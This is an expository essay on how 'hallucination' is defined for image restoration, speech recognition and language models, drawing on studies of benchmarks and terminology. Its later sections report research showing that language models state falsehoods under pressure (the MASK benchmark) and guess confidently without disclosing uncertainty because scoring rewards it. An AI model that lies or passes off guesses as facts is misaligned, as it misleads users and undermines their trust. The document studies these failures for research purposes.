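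*Deepfakes and depiction* (2023) similarly distinguishes deepfakes, which are realistic pictures or videos that a learning program has made or altered, from real photographs. A deepfake depicts someone only insofar as its creator intends it to, as a drawing does, while a photograph doesn't depend on intention in this way. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, complicates this distinction. If a user names a person in a prompt, the picture's resemblance to that person doesn't depend on what the user believes, so in that respect the picture is like a photograph.

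A restored face fits neither description well. The part that the camera recorded still depends on the person photographed. The rest, including the details of the eyes, comes from faces in the training set, and was neither recorded by the camera nor intended by the user. But the entire picture looks like a photograph, so a viewer is likely to treat all of it as evidence, including eyes that they wouldn't have relied on if they were blurred.

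The "takes it" half of the proposal has odd consequences. A novel would become a hallucination if a reader mistook it for history. Hyska also argues that what a photograph can show depends on what the audience thinks people can fake, and that realistic synthetic images are reducing real photographs to a means of telling. If viewers became so suspicious that they took no picture as a report, image models would stop hallucinating by this definition, even if the models hadn't changed. Keeping only the "offers it" half avoids both results, but then a disclaimer like the one in Goodyear could excuse a picture that the police still want people to act on.

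### One restored face, two uses

Suppose a program enlarges a group photograph from 1920 in which a great-grandfather's face is a dozen pixels wide, and gives him clear eyes and a narrow nose. His family frames the result, and nobody relies on the nose for anything. Years later, a relative compares the framed picture with an archive photograph of an unnamed man and decides from the nose that the two are different men. The restored picture hasn't changed, but if hallucination requires a report, the nose has arguably become one now that the relative has used it as evidence.

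An enhanced family photograph may be misleading even when it is only a keepsake. In *Please ban AI generated images*, a post on the forum of the genealogy site FamilySearch, JonoT objects to "enhanced" pictures of his ancestors because he sees a real photograph as evidence of a real moment. This is one user's opinion, but people who hang up such a picture usually intend it to show the actual person.

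The change of use can take hours instead of years. Police in League City, Texas, used a design platform's AI features to clarify a blurry booking photo, then distributed it in a press release and on social media, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. In another case, X users asked the chatbot Grok to enhance FBI images of a suspect, and PolitiFact found that it had produced a different person. Other users then compared that face with the arrested man's mugshot and concluded that they were different people, so the invented face served as evidence that the authorities had the wrong man.

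After an immigration agent fatally shot someone in Minneapolis, users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, who wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, and the resulting image circulated as his face. The videos held no evidence of what the mask covered. Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, warned that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details" and can produce a clear picture that is worthless for identifying anyone (NPR, 2026).

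*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, covers both uses without deciding what to call the enhanced picture. It allows investigators, with extreme caution, to search a face database with an enhanced image, but they must compare any candidate with the original image to decide whether that person is a possible match. Enhancement can also make the search less accurate. In one example, a frame from a security camera brought up the right person with a low score, but after enhancement that person no longer appeared among the candidates. NIST knows of no research on how widely investigators use such tools.

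An obvious objection to the report proposal is that how a picture is used affects the harm it does, but not how the program made it. The program took the great-grandfather's nose from faces in its training data, and nothing that happened later at the archive changed that. An engineer who wants to improve the program has to know which features the original pixels support, and can't wait to learn how the picture will be used.

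This reply seems right for restoration. It works less well as a general rule, because the dragon's colour and the melody of a synthetic voice also come from the prior, and hardly anyone would call them hallucinations. A rule that leaves them out has to count an invented detail only if there was something for it to be right or wrong about. The great-grandfather's nose had a definite shape, so the nose in the picture is unsupported content about a real thing, whether the picture hangs on a wall or is kept in an archive. The dragon's colour has nothing real to match, and the melody does only if the voice is supposed to reproduce how a particular person spoke.

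Under this definition, whether an output is a hallucination depends on the task but not on the audience. The definition counts the family's purchase as a hallucination even though they were happy with it, which is roughly how Baker and Kanade used the word in 2000.

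## Do the proposed unified definitions give consistent verdicts?

One way to define hallucination is by whether an invented detail had something real to match, which separates a wrongly restored nose from the colour of an imaginary dragon. Several researchers have proposed definitions meant to cover many tasks, but these often give different verdicts on the same output.

### A false claim about a chosen world

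Liu and colleagues, who published *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026, want anyone who reports a hallucination to specify what the output should have matched. The reference world is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a source document, the official record of Nobel prizes or the position on a chessboard. The view is the part of that world that the model receives. A conflict policy determines which source prevails if two disagree, for example a retrieved document over the model's memory. Given an input x, these choices assign a truth value to each claim c in the output:

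T(x, c) = true, false or unknown

The output is a hallucination if at least one claim that the user can observe is false.

In their Sherlock Holmes case, where the model's answer contradicts the passage in the prompt, the verdict depends on the reference world:

| Claim in the answer | If the passage is the reference world | If the real world is |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | unknown | true |
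| Holmes has no real address | false | true |
| Verdict | hallucination | no hallucination |

The summarisation researcher and the researcher on factual questions are therefore both right, given the reference world each has in mind. The definition makes their disagreement explicit, but it doesn't determine which world the user meant. Nobody has a complete reference world for open questions, so Liu and colleagues suggest a fixed substitute, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia. An answer that contradicts the copy then counts as a hallucination even if the copy is wrong.

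The definition does not distinguish false answers given without the relevant information from false answers that conflict with information the model received. In the 2023 Nobel Prize example, the view is empty because the model receives no information about the winner, but its false answer still counts as a hallucination. The same answer would get the same label if the model had been given the winner's name.

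The value "unknown" causes more problems. In another example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model names a capital, Freedstadt, and adds that the country has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues label the capital false and the population unknown. The model made up both, but under their definition an answer giving only the population would not be a hallucination.

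Extrinsic hallucinations weaken Liu and colleagues' claim that their new definition includes the earlier ones. The source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination, so it would normally count as unknown rather than false. An evaluator can make it false by declaring the source complete, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about a company's earnings. But then, if a summary correctly added the company's home city, that would count as false too.

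Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors caused by a wrong picture of the reference world. This excludes planning errors, in which the model has a correct picture of the situation but chooses a bad action. It also excludes incentive errors, in which the model may register its own uncertainty but training or prompting has led it to answer confidently anyway. Their formal definition cannot make this distinction because it covers only the claims in the output, so a false date counts as a hallucination whatever caused it. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, which fits the formal definition but conflicts with their exclusion of incentive errors.

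### Their replies to rival views

Some researchers, including Kalai and colleagues, see hallucination mainly as a calibration problem, in which a model fails to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues reply with the example of a program that operates web pages and has missed the "Submit" button on a page. If the program is well calibrated, it can admit that it doesn't know how to continue, but it still can't finish the task. They are right about that, but a program that admits its uncertainty makes no false claim. By Liu and colleagues' own definition, then, calibration has prevented the hallucination, and the program's inability to finish the task is a different problem.

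They argue that retrieval does not fully solve hallucination, because a model can misread a retrieved document. Some questions also require reasoning, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

Other critics doubt that a common definition is useful, since summarisers and web-browsing programs need different engineering. Liu and colleagues answer that a common structure helps predict which remedies will work where. Retrieval helps a lot if the reference world consists of documents, and much less if it is the changing state of a running program. A common structure also explains how a model can improve on tests of faithful summaries while getting worse on tests of facts. These are good reasons to state the reference world, but one could do that without calling every mismatch a hallucination.

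The definition's four worked examples all involve text or actions: a summary, an answer from memory, an answer based on a document, and a click on a button that isn't there. A picture contains no sentences, so the definition leaves it to the designer of each test to turn the picture into claims. A picture of a park could yield thousands of claims, from "there is a bench" to "the bench casts a short shadow", and the verdict can depend on which ones the designer picks.

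### A check that changes direction

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include generated images. It defines a hallucination as an output containing any claim that the input contradicts or does not support. Its test set, published in September 2026, has 10,000 samples from six tasks: describing images, videos and sound recordings, and generating each of the three from a written prompt.

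Their detector uses a language model to split a text into short claims. Specialised models then check each claim against the image, video or recording, and another language model combines their findings. For a caption, the text is the output, so the detector checks whether the photograph supports each of the caption's claims. For a generated picture, the text is the prompt, so the detector checks whether the picture shows what the user asked for.

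This reverses the direction of the check. Suppose that a photograph shows a red bench in a park, or that a prompt asks for one:

| Error in the output | Caption of the photograph | Picture made from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| adds a dog | detectable | not checked |
| leaves out the bench | not checked | detectable |
| makes the bench green | detectable | detectable |

By the definition's wording, the dog in the picture should count as a hallucination because the prompt does not support it. But the prompt does not support the grass, the weather or the shape of the bench either, so every generated picture would be a hallucination. Checking only the prompt's claims avoids this, but then the detector checks captions for invented content and pictures for neglected instructions. Yang and colleagues list introducing non-existent objects as a type of hallucination in all six tasks, but their method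 can find an added object in a generated picture only if the prompt rules it out, for example by asking for an empty park.

They score the detector with a measure called macro-F1. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated claims that the detector flags. They compute it for hallucinated claims and again for the remaining claims, and average the two:

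| Medium | Describing it in words | Generating it from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| Video | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Audio | 74.1 | 73.4 |

These figures measure how well the detector works, so they don't show that models hallucinate more about sound than about pictures. They also depend heavily on the checking models, which were much larger for images and video than for audio. When Yang and colleagues replaced the large video-checking models with small ones, the video scores fell from 76.6 to 62.5 and from 74.8 to 59.3, well below the audio scores.

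The comparison with earlier detectors is similarly uneven. The full system used GPT-5.2 for the final step, while the best earlier detector on images used GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 instead, the new system scored 78.4 and 76.8 on the two image tasks, slightly below the earlier detector's 78.9 and 78.5. It stayed ahead on video and audio, but by less than two points.

Yang and colleagues report that 42.8% of the samples were hallucinated, with rates of 39.2% for descriptions and 48.1% for generated media. These are not rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the proportions of media, tasks and error types, and drew many of the image prompts from collections that test difficult combinations of objects and properties. They also discarded about 24% of the initial samples because the annotators did not all agree, so borderline cases are missing. Among generated videos, the rate rose from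 23.2% for the simplest prompts to 40.3% for the most complex, so a different selection of prompts would have changed the overall rate. The gap between 39.2% and 48.1% means little because the two figures count different errors.

### Six cases

A definition common in research on diffusion models ignores both the input and the truth. Aithal and colleagues define the set of hallucinations as

H = {x : q(x) < ε}

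where x is an output, q(x) is its probability in real data, and ε is zero or vanishingly small. An output is thus a hallucination if it practically never occurs in reality, such as the blends that result from mode interpolation.

*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition with almost the same formula, and divides all other outputs into those that nearly copy a training example and those that are new but possible. Some of its tests used pictures of playing cards and chess positions, where simple rules determine whether a picture is valid. Its training method reduced hallucinations by up to about a quarter, which means fewer impossible pictures but not necessarily pictures that match their prompts better. Under this definition, a picture of a valid chess position is not a hallucination even if the user asked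 for a different position. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it is one if the requested position is the reference world.

Under the prior-filling account, a hallucination could also be defined as content that the prior supplies and the evidence does not settle. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar published definition of confabulation, in which a language model fills gaps in its information with plausible-sounding words.

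The table applies the four definitions to six outputs:

- A recogniser writes "thanks for watching" over silence.
- A restoration program gives a blurred face a sharp nose of the wrong shape.
- A prompt asks for a waving hand, and the hand in the picture has six fingers.
- A prompt asks for a red bench in a park, and the picture also contains a dog.
- A language model gives a false birthday for a little-known chemist.
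- A summary correctly adds Mr Juncker's first name, which the article omits.

| Case | Makes a false claim | Makes a claim the input does not support | Practically never occurs in real data | Comes from the prior, unsettled by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase over silence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wrong restored face | yes, if the original is the reference | yes | no | yes |
| Six-fingered hand | depends on the reference | yes | yes | yes |
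| Unrequested dog | no | yes, but the detector does not check | no | yes |
| False birthday | yes, unless incentives caused it | yes | no | yes, if the model has not stored the date |
| True addition to a summary | no | yes | no | depends on what counts as evidence |

The definitions could all agree only on the six-fingered hand, and only if the evaluator includes ordinary anatomy in the reference world. Even then, their reasons would differ: the hand contradicts anatomy, the prompt does not mention a sixth finger, no such hand appears in the data, and the learned prior supplied it. The survey by Chen and colleagues defines hallucination as any inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge, which would also include the hand. It would exclude the unrequested dog in the park, which is consistent with both.

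The test of real data doesn't count five of the six cases as hallucinations because it ignores the input. "Thanks for watching" is a common sentence, the restored face could belong to somebody, and the false birthday is a possible date. A revised test could check whether the output ever occurs with that particular input. "Thanks for watching" over silence would then count as a hallucination if every silent recording in the data had an empty transcript. But Whisper's training data may have paired silence with such phrases, so the verdict would depend on whether faulty pairs are part of the "real" distribution.

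The column for unsupported claims contains only "yes", but the definition, taken literally, also counts correct outputs as hallucinations. The prompt for a waving hand does not mention five fingers, and a question about a birthday does not contain the date, so a normal hand and a correct birthday would both count. Yang and colleagues designed the definition for pairs of text and media, however, and their six tasks do not include answers from memory, summaries of articles or restored photographs.

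The prior-filling definition has a similar weakness. It also counts the five-fingered hand as a hallucination, and it counts a guess at the chemist's birthday as one even if the guess is correct. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model produced the answer, but it doesn't help them tell whether the answer is wrong.

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, whether the restored face is a hallucination depends on whether the evaluator has the original image. If the evaluator has it, the claim that the man has a narrow nose is false. If only the blurred version survives, the evaluator would have to mark the claim as unknown, and the same picture would no longer be a hallucination. The test of support doesn't have this problem, because it needs only the blurred version.

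The true addition, Juncker's first name, passes the truth test whether the reference world is the article, where the name is unknown, or the real world, where it is correct, but it fails the support test. The annotation rules of Mickus and colleagues would also treat such an addition to a caption as unsupported. Under the prior-filling definition, the verdict depends on what counts as evidence. If stored facts count, the model's knowledge of Juncker supports the name, but if only the article counts, the name came from the prior.

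Whether the wrong birthday counts as a hallucination can depend on why the model gave it. If the model gave a date only because training had rewarded guessing, Liu and colleagues' discussion excludes the error, though their formula includes it. If the model had stored the right date but gave a more common one, the error is a conflict, which the strict prior-filling definition excludes. A user who sees only the date can't tell which of these happened.

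### Would "confabulation" be clearer?

Given this disagreement, some people would rather replace the word "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* examined 333 definitions from the decade up to October 2023, found no consistent one, and listed alternatives including confabulation, delusion and fabrication.

Confabulation, the medical term for producing false memories without intending to deceive, has the most support as a replacement for "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer it because a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus and language models have no sensory experiences. Beren Millidge had already recommended it in *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023). Smith and colleagues concede that the word is less familiar and vivid.

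"Confabulation" probably doesn't avoid suggesting a mind, since a false memory still requires someone who remembers. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate* describes an exchange in which Thornton recommended the word for invented references. Brender objected that a definition based on not intending to deceive implies intentions, and therefore goals. *AI Hallucinations* reports another objection to "hallucination", that it stigmatises people with schizophrenia by linking their symptoms to faulty machines, but adds that confabulation and delusion are also connected with mental illness.

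A more practical difficulty is that researchers have already given "confabulation" incompatible technical meanings. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, it means an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, so that it changes with the random seed. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* was still using it in that sense in April 2026. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists whatever the seed, the prompt or the amount of randomness. Suppose a model confidently answers the same question about a birthday many times:

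| Answers | Confabulation as arbitrary error | Confabulation as persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| always the same wrong date | no | yes |
| a different wrong date each time | yes | yes |
| sometimes the right date, sometimes a wrong one | yes | no |

Two researchers who both measured "confabulation" could thus count largely different errors. They may also classify the same example differently. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* uses the well-known question about Moses and the ark to illustrate confabulation, while Kim and colleagues use it to illustrate semantic illusion.

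Sui and colleagues add another meaning by defining confabulation as a tendency to turn incomplete information into a coherent story, which they argue can be useful. As evidence, they scored replies in three collections of dialogue from 0 to 1 for how much they resembled stories. In one collection, hallucinated replies averaged 0.62 and truthful ones 0.52, but people had written those replies, so the difference is weak evidence about language models. In the collection where ChatGPT had written the hallucinated replies, the averages were much closer, at 0.655 and 0.638.

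Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, propose several psychological terms instead of one. They accept confabulation as a general description and add others, such as suggestibility for answers that adopt a false premise in the prompt, and source amnesia for failing to recall where information came from. In their example of source amnesia, a model described animals that feed on dead organic matter and, when asked for a citation, supplied a paper that does not exist. Suggestibility is a useful label because it identifies something in the prompt that one can change. Source amnesia is less convincing because the model also invented a source, which most people would call confabulation. Berberette and colleagues note that several of the categories overlap.

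### Misperceived input and false statements

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* suggests keeping both "hallucination" and "confabulation". "Hallucination" fits speech recognisers better because they convert an incoming signal into words, which can depart from the signal much as a false perception does. "Confabulation" fits a language model that makes a false statement where information is missing. If the model repeats an error from its training data, it is misinformed, and neither word applies.

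This division has some merit, because it separates systems whose output can be compared with a signal from systems that answer from memory. It easily classifies two of the six cases, the phrase over silence and the false birthday, and "hallucination" could be extended to the restored face. The hand and the dog fit neither word, because the program had no signal to misperceive and was not asked to remember anything. The true addition to the summary is also hard to classify, because it is not false.

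The division is also hard to apply to models that answer questions about pictures. A model that reports two ears in a picture of a four-eared rabbit may have misperceived the picture or relied on what it learned about rabbits, and the answer is the same in both cases. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2024 test set HallusionBench uses "language hallucination" for cases in which strong priors override the picture and "visual illusion" for failures of perception. Using "hallucination" for the error that does not start with perception is nearly the reverse of the proposal from psychiatry.

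### Fabrications and guesses

The term "fabrication" avoids the psychiatric associations of "hallucination". Emsley (2023), the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, chose "fabrications and falsifications" in *ChatGPT*, written after trying the chatbot as an aid to planning a study. Both words name scientific misconduct, so they convey how serious an invented reference is, but they also suggest intent. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* proposes "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency" to direct attention to the data and the design of the model.

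"Fabrication" is more useful with a narrow meaning. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, uses it for the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and states that it implies no human-like intent to deceive. Under that definition, an invented journal article is a fabrication, but a real article cited with the wrong year is not. Readers can easily check whether the term applies, and they learn from it what went wrong. It cannot replace "hallucination", because few errors in speech and images involve invented evidence of this kind.

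Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues for naming hallucinations after their cause. If a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, a student who doesn't know who negotiated a treaty loses nothing by writing "John Smith", a name that the essay estimates one person in 10,000 has. Most students are too embarrassed to do this, but a language model has no such embarrassment.

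"Guess" describes the false birthday well, and guesses are the kind of error that Liu and colleagues try to exclude. The word fits a consistently repeated misconception less well, because the model may have learned the error from its training data as firmly as it learned true facts. It also doesn't explain a sixth finger. Liu and colleagues consider banning or entirely replacing "hallucination" unrealistic because the word is too well established.

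## What does the account imply for the honesty of language models?

When a language model gives a false answer, it may have made an honest mistake, guessed without saying so, or lied. The reader sees the same sentence in all three cases, which differ in how the sentence relates to what the model represents as true.

Suppose a user asks where a little-known chemist was born, and the model answers "Vienna" when the correct answer is Graz. Suppose also that we could see the probability the model gives each city. If it gives Vienna 90%, because nearly every chemist from the same institute was born there, the answer is simply an error. If it gives Vienna 12% and no other city more, the model has guessed without saying so. If it gives Graz 95% but writes "Vienna" under pressure from the prompt to support a museum's false claim, it has stated what it represents as false, which is roughly what people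 mean by lying.

The prior-filling account explains why the model's error was Vienna and not Lima, since the prior supplied the city. It doesn't explain why the model answered at all or left out its doubt. It also doesn't explain the lie, because the evidence had settled the matter. There an instruction rather than a learned expectation about birthplaces overrode the evidence, though one could still call the lie a conflict.

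### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

A test that only compares answers with the facts can't tell a lie from a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. Their benchmark elicits what a model represents as true, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and checks whether the two contradict each other. For the chemist from Graz, there are four possible results:

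| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | Graz | yes | yes |
| Graz | Vienna | yes | no |
| Vienna | Vienna | no | yes |
| Vienna | Graz | no | no |

In the last row the model says something true and is still dishonest.

The benchmark has over 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure they apply. Some examples involve well-documented facts and a situation that makes lying convenient. Others put private facts in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and encourage the model to tell the user a false story. The rest test whether a model sticks to a falsehood it has already told, invents statistics, continues a draft that contains falsehoods, or writes disinformation on request.

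Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models of early 2025 did well on existing tests of truthfulness, yet showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. If gaps in knowledge caused these lies, better-informed models should have lied less. The finding is therefore good evidence that lying needs its own explanation.

The prior may still contribute to some of the six kinds. Texts that begin with false claims usually contain more of them later, so a model that continues a false draft is doing what it learned in its first training. Contradictory answers count as lying only if the model's belief is stable, and the rewording tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues showed that a model can contradict itself without any pressure.

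### Why true training text still leads to errors

Most people who say that a chatbot hallucinates probably mean undisclosed guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give the most developed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

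The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of text, creates a tendency to err, and that the way developers test models afterwards sustains that tendency.

The first half assumes that all the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it calls a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

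generator's error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and those texts' share of real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the data better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The proof covers two kinds of misclassification. An error that the model classifies as valid has a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its weight in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generator's error rate as to the misclassification rate. A valid text that the model classifies as an error raises the generator's error rate indirectly. If such texts make up some share of real text, a model with a small δ must put about the same share of its probability below the threshold. Because there are few valid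 texts, most of that probability goes to errors.

The lower bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as with a birthday that never appears in the training text. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Because no date passes the threshold, δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

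A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the formula because, if that answer never occurs in the real text, δ is 1 and the lower limit disappears. The theorem therefore restricts models that closely imitate their training text, and later training can move a model away from imitating it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the work, denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

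### Facts that appear once

The theorem also allows an estimate of how often gaps will lead to errors, using Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. If someone counts 1,000 birds and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the count, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A model that imitates such text has no basis for those dates, so at least about 20% of its birthday statements should be wrong.

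For N training examples and a share s of facts seen once, the full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million examples and at least 18% for a hundred million, so the simple rule needs a great deal of data. The guaranteed minimum can't be raised much above s, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a method whose error rate is at most slightly above s.

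Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false-statement rate stayed well below the share of facts seen once, but miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, also rose.

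They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. The remedy is slightly odd because it works by making the model overconfident about facts it has learned well, but the result supports δ's role in the theorem.

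Not all errors come from rare facts. The titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores lists of titles less reliably than a database would. DeepSeek-V3 also answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The question contained the evidence, but the model processes tokens rather than letters, which made the evidence hard to use.

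### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove such errors. The second half of the argument explains why guessing survives. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. Guessing then earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. With a penalty L for a wrong answer and a confidence p, the expected score for guessing is

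p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess at 30% | Score for abstaining | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing a birthday at random, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench might give "I don't know" only 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6.

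The claim is that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, though OpenAI concedes that benchmarks don't train models. The evidence that similar rewards in training have this effect is more direct. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues in which training on school mathematics problems made models more likely to call tools they did not have. The problems involved no tools, but the training rewarded only correct numbers. Ravikumar also cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average across two pairs of models.

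Two OpenAI models show how a benchmark can favour the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then repeated the test with an instruction that only correct answers would count, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
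| GPT-5-mini | question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. About 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly held back answers that would have been wrong.

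### Stating the rules in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself, for example by saying that a wrong answer costs one point. They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple check against guessing. The model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree; if they don't, it abstains. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without the check and with it:

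| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. A penalty reverses this whether or not the question mentions it. Stating the penalty helps in a different way. Without the check, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, which suggests that the model had been guessing partly because nothing in the question discouraged it.

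Scores also rose, by 0.01 to 0.02, when there was no penalty and the rule was stated. Abstaining makes no sense under that rule, so the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers instead. The result therefore doesn't show that the original check can have no downside.

Stating the rule didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people seldom state a scoring rule when they ask a question, and that a choice between right, wrong and abstaining excludes hedged answers such as "I would guess Vienna".

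### Do speech and image models face the same incentive?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for language models only, so any extension to speech and images is an inference from how researchers score those systems. The usual count of word errors treats a wrong word and a missing word as one error each, so a recogniser scores no worse by guessing at a mumbled word than by leaving it out. Words invented during silence do add errors, but most test collections contain little silence, so this penalty seldom applies. A recogniser trained to output nothing during silence may also score worse if it drops faint speech.

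In image restoration, a judge who rewards sharpness gives little credit for a blurred average, much as an exam gives no credit for a blank answer. The parallel is looser here because squared error favours the blurred average, so restoration has always had a score that rewards caution. Sharp guesses persist at least partly because people like looking at them.

The parallel fails because the systems differ in what else they could have produced. A language model can write "probably Vienna, but I'm not sure", give a percentage, or reply "in autumn" when it doesn't know the exact date. A speech recogniser also writes words, but they stand for somebody else's, so "I'm not sure" in a transcript would look like part of the speech. A restored picture has no means of stating uncertainty. A language model that presents a guess as a fact could have given an honest answer in the same vocabulary, so the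 question of honesty arises more directly for language.

### Can a model tell when it should abstain?

A model can only disclose that it is guessing if something inside it distinguishes guesses from knowledge. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten fairly small open models. Just before each model wrote its first word, they took the highest score of any word that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any word that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or admitted ignorance in 97.6% of cases.

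Some of the questions had no definitive answer. Others came with a passage that lacked the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was lower for the unanswerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%.

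Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Components in earlier layers push the model towards answering, and components in later layers counteract this, often too weakly. A small classifier based on these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model at deciding when to answer, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in control rather than knowledge.

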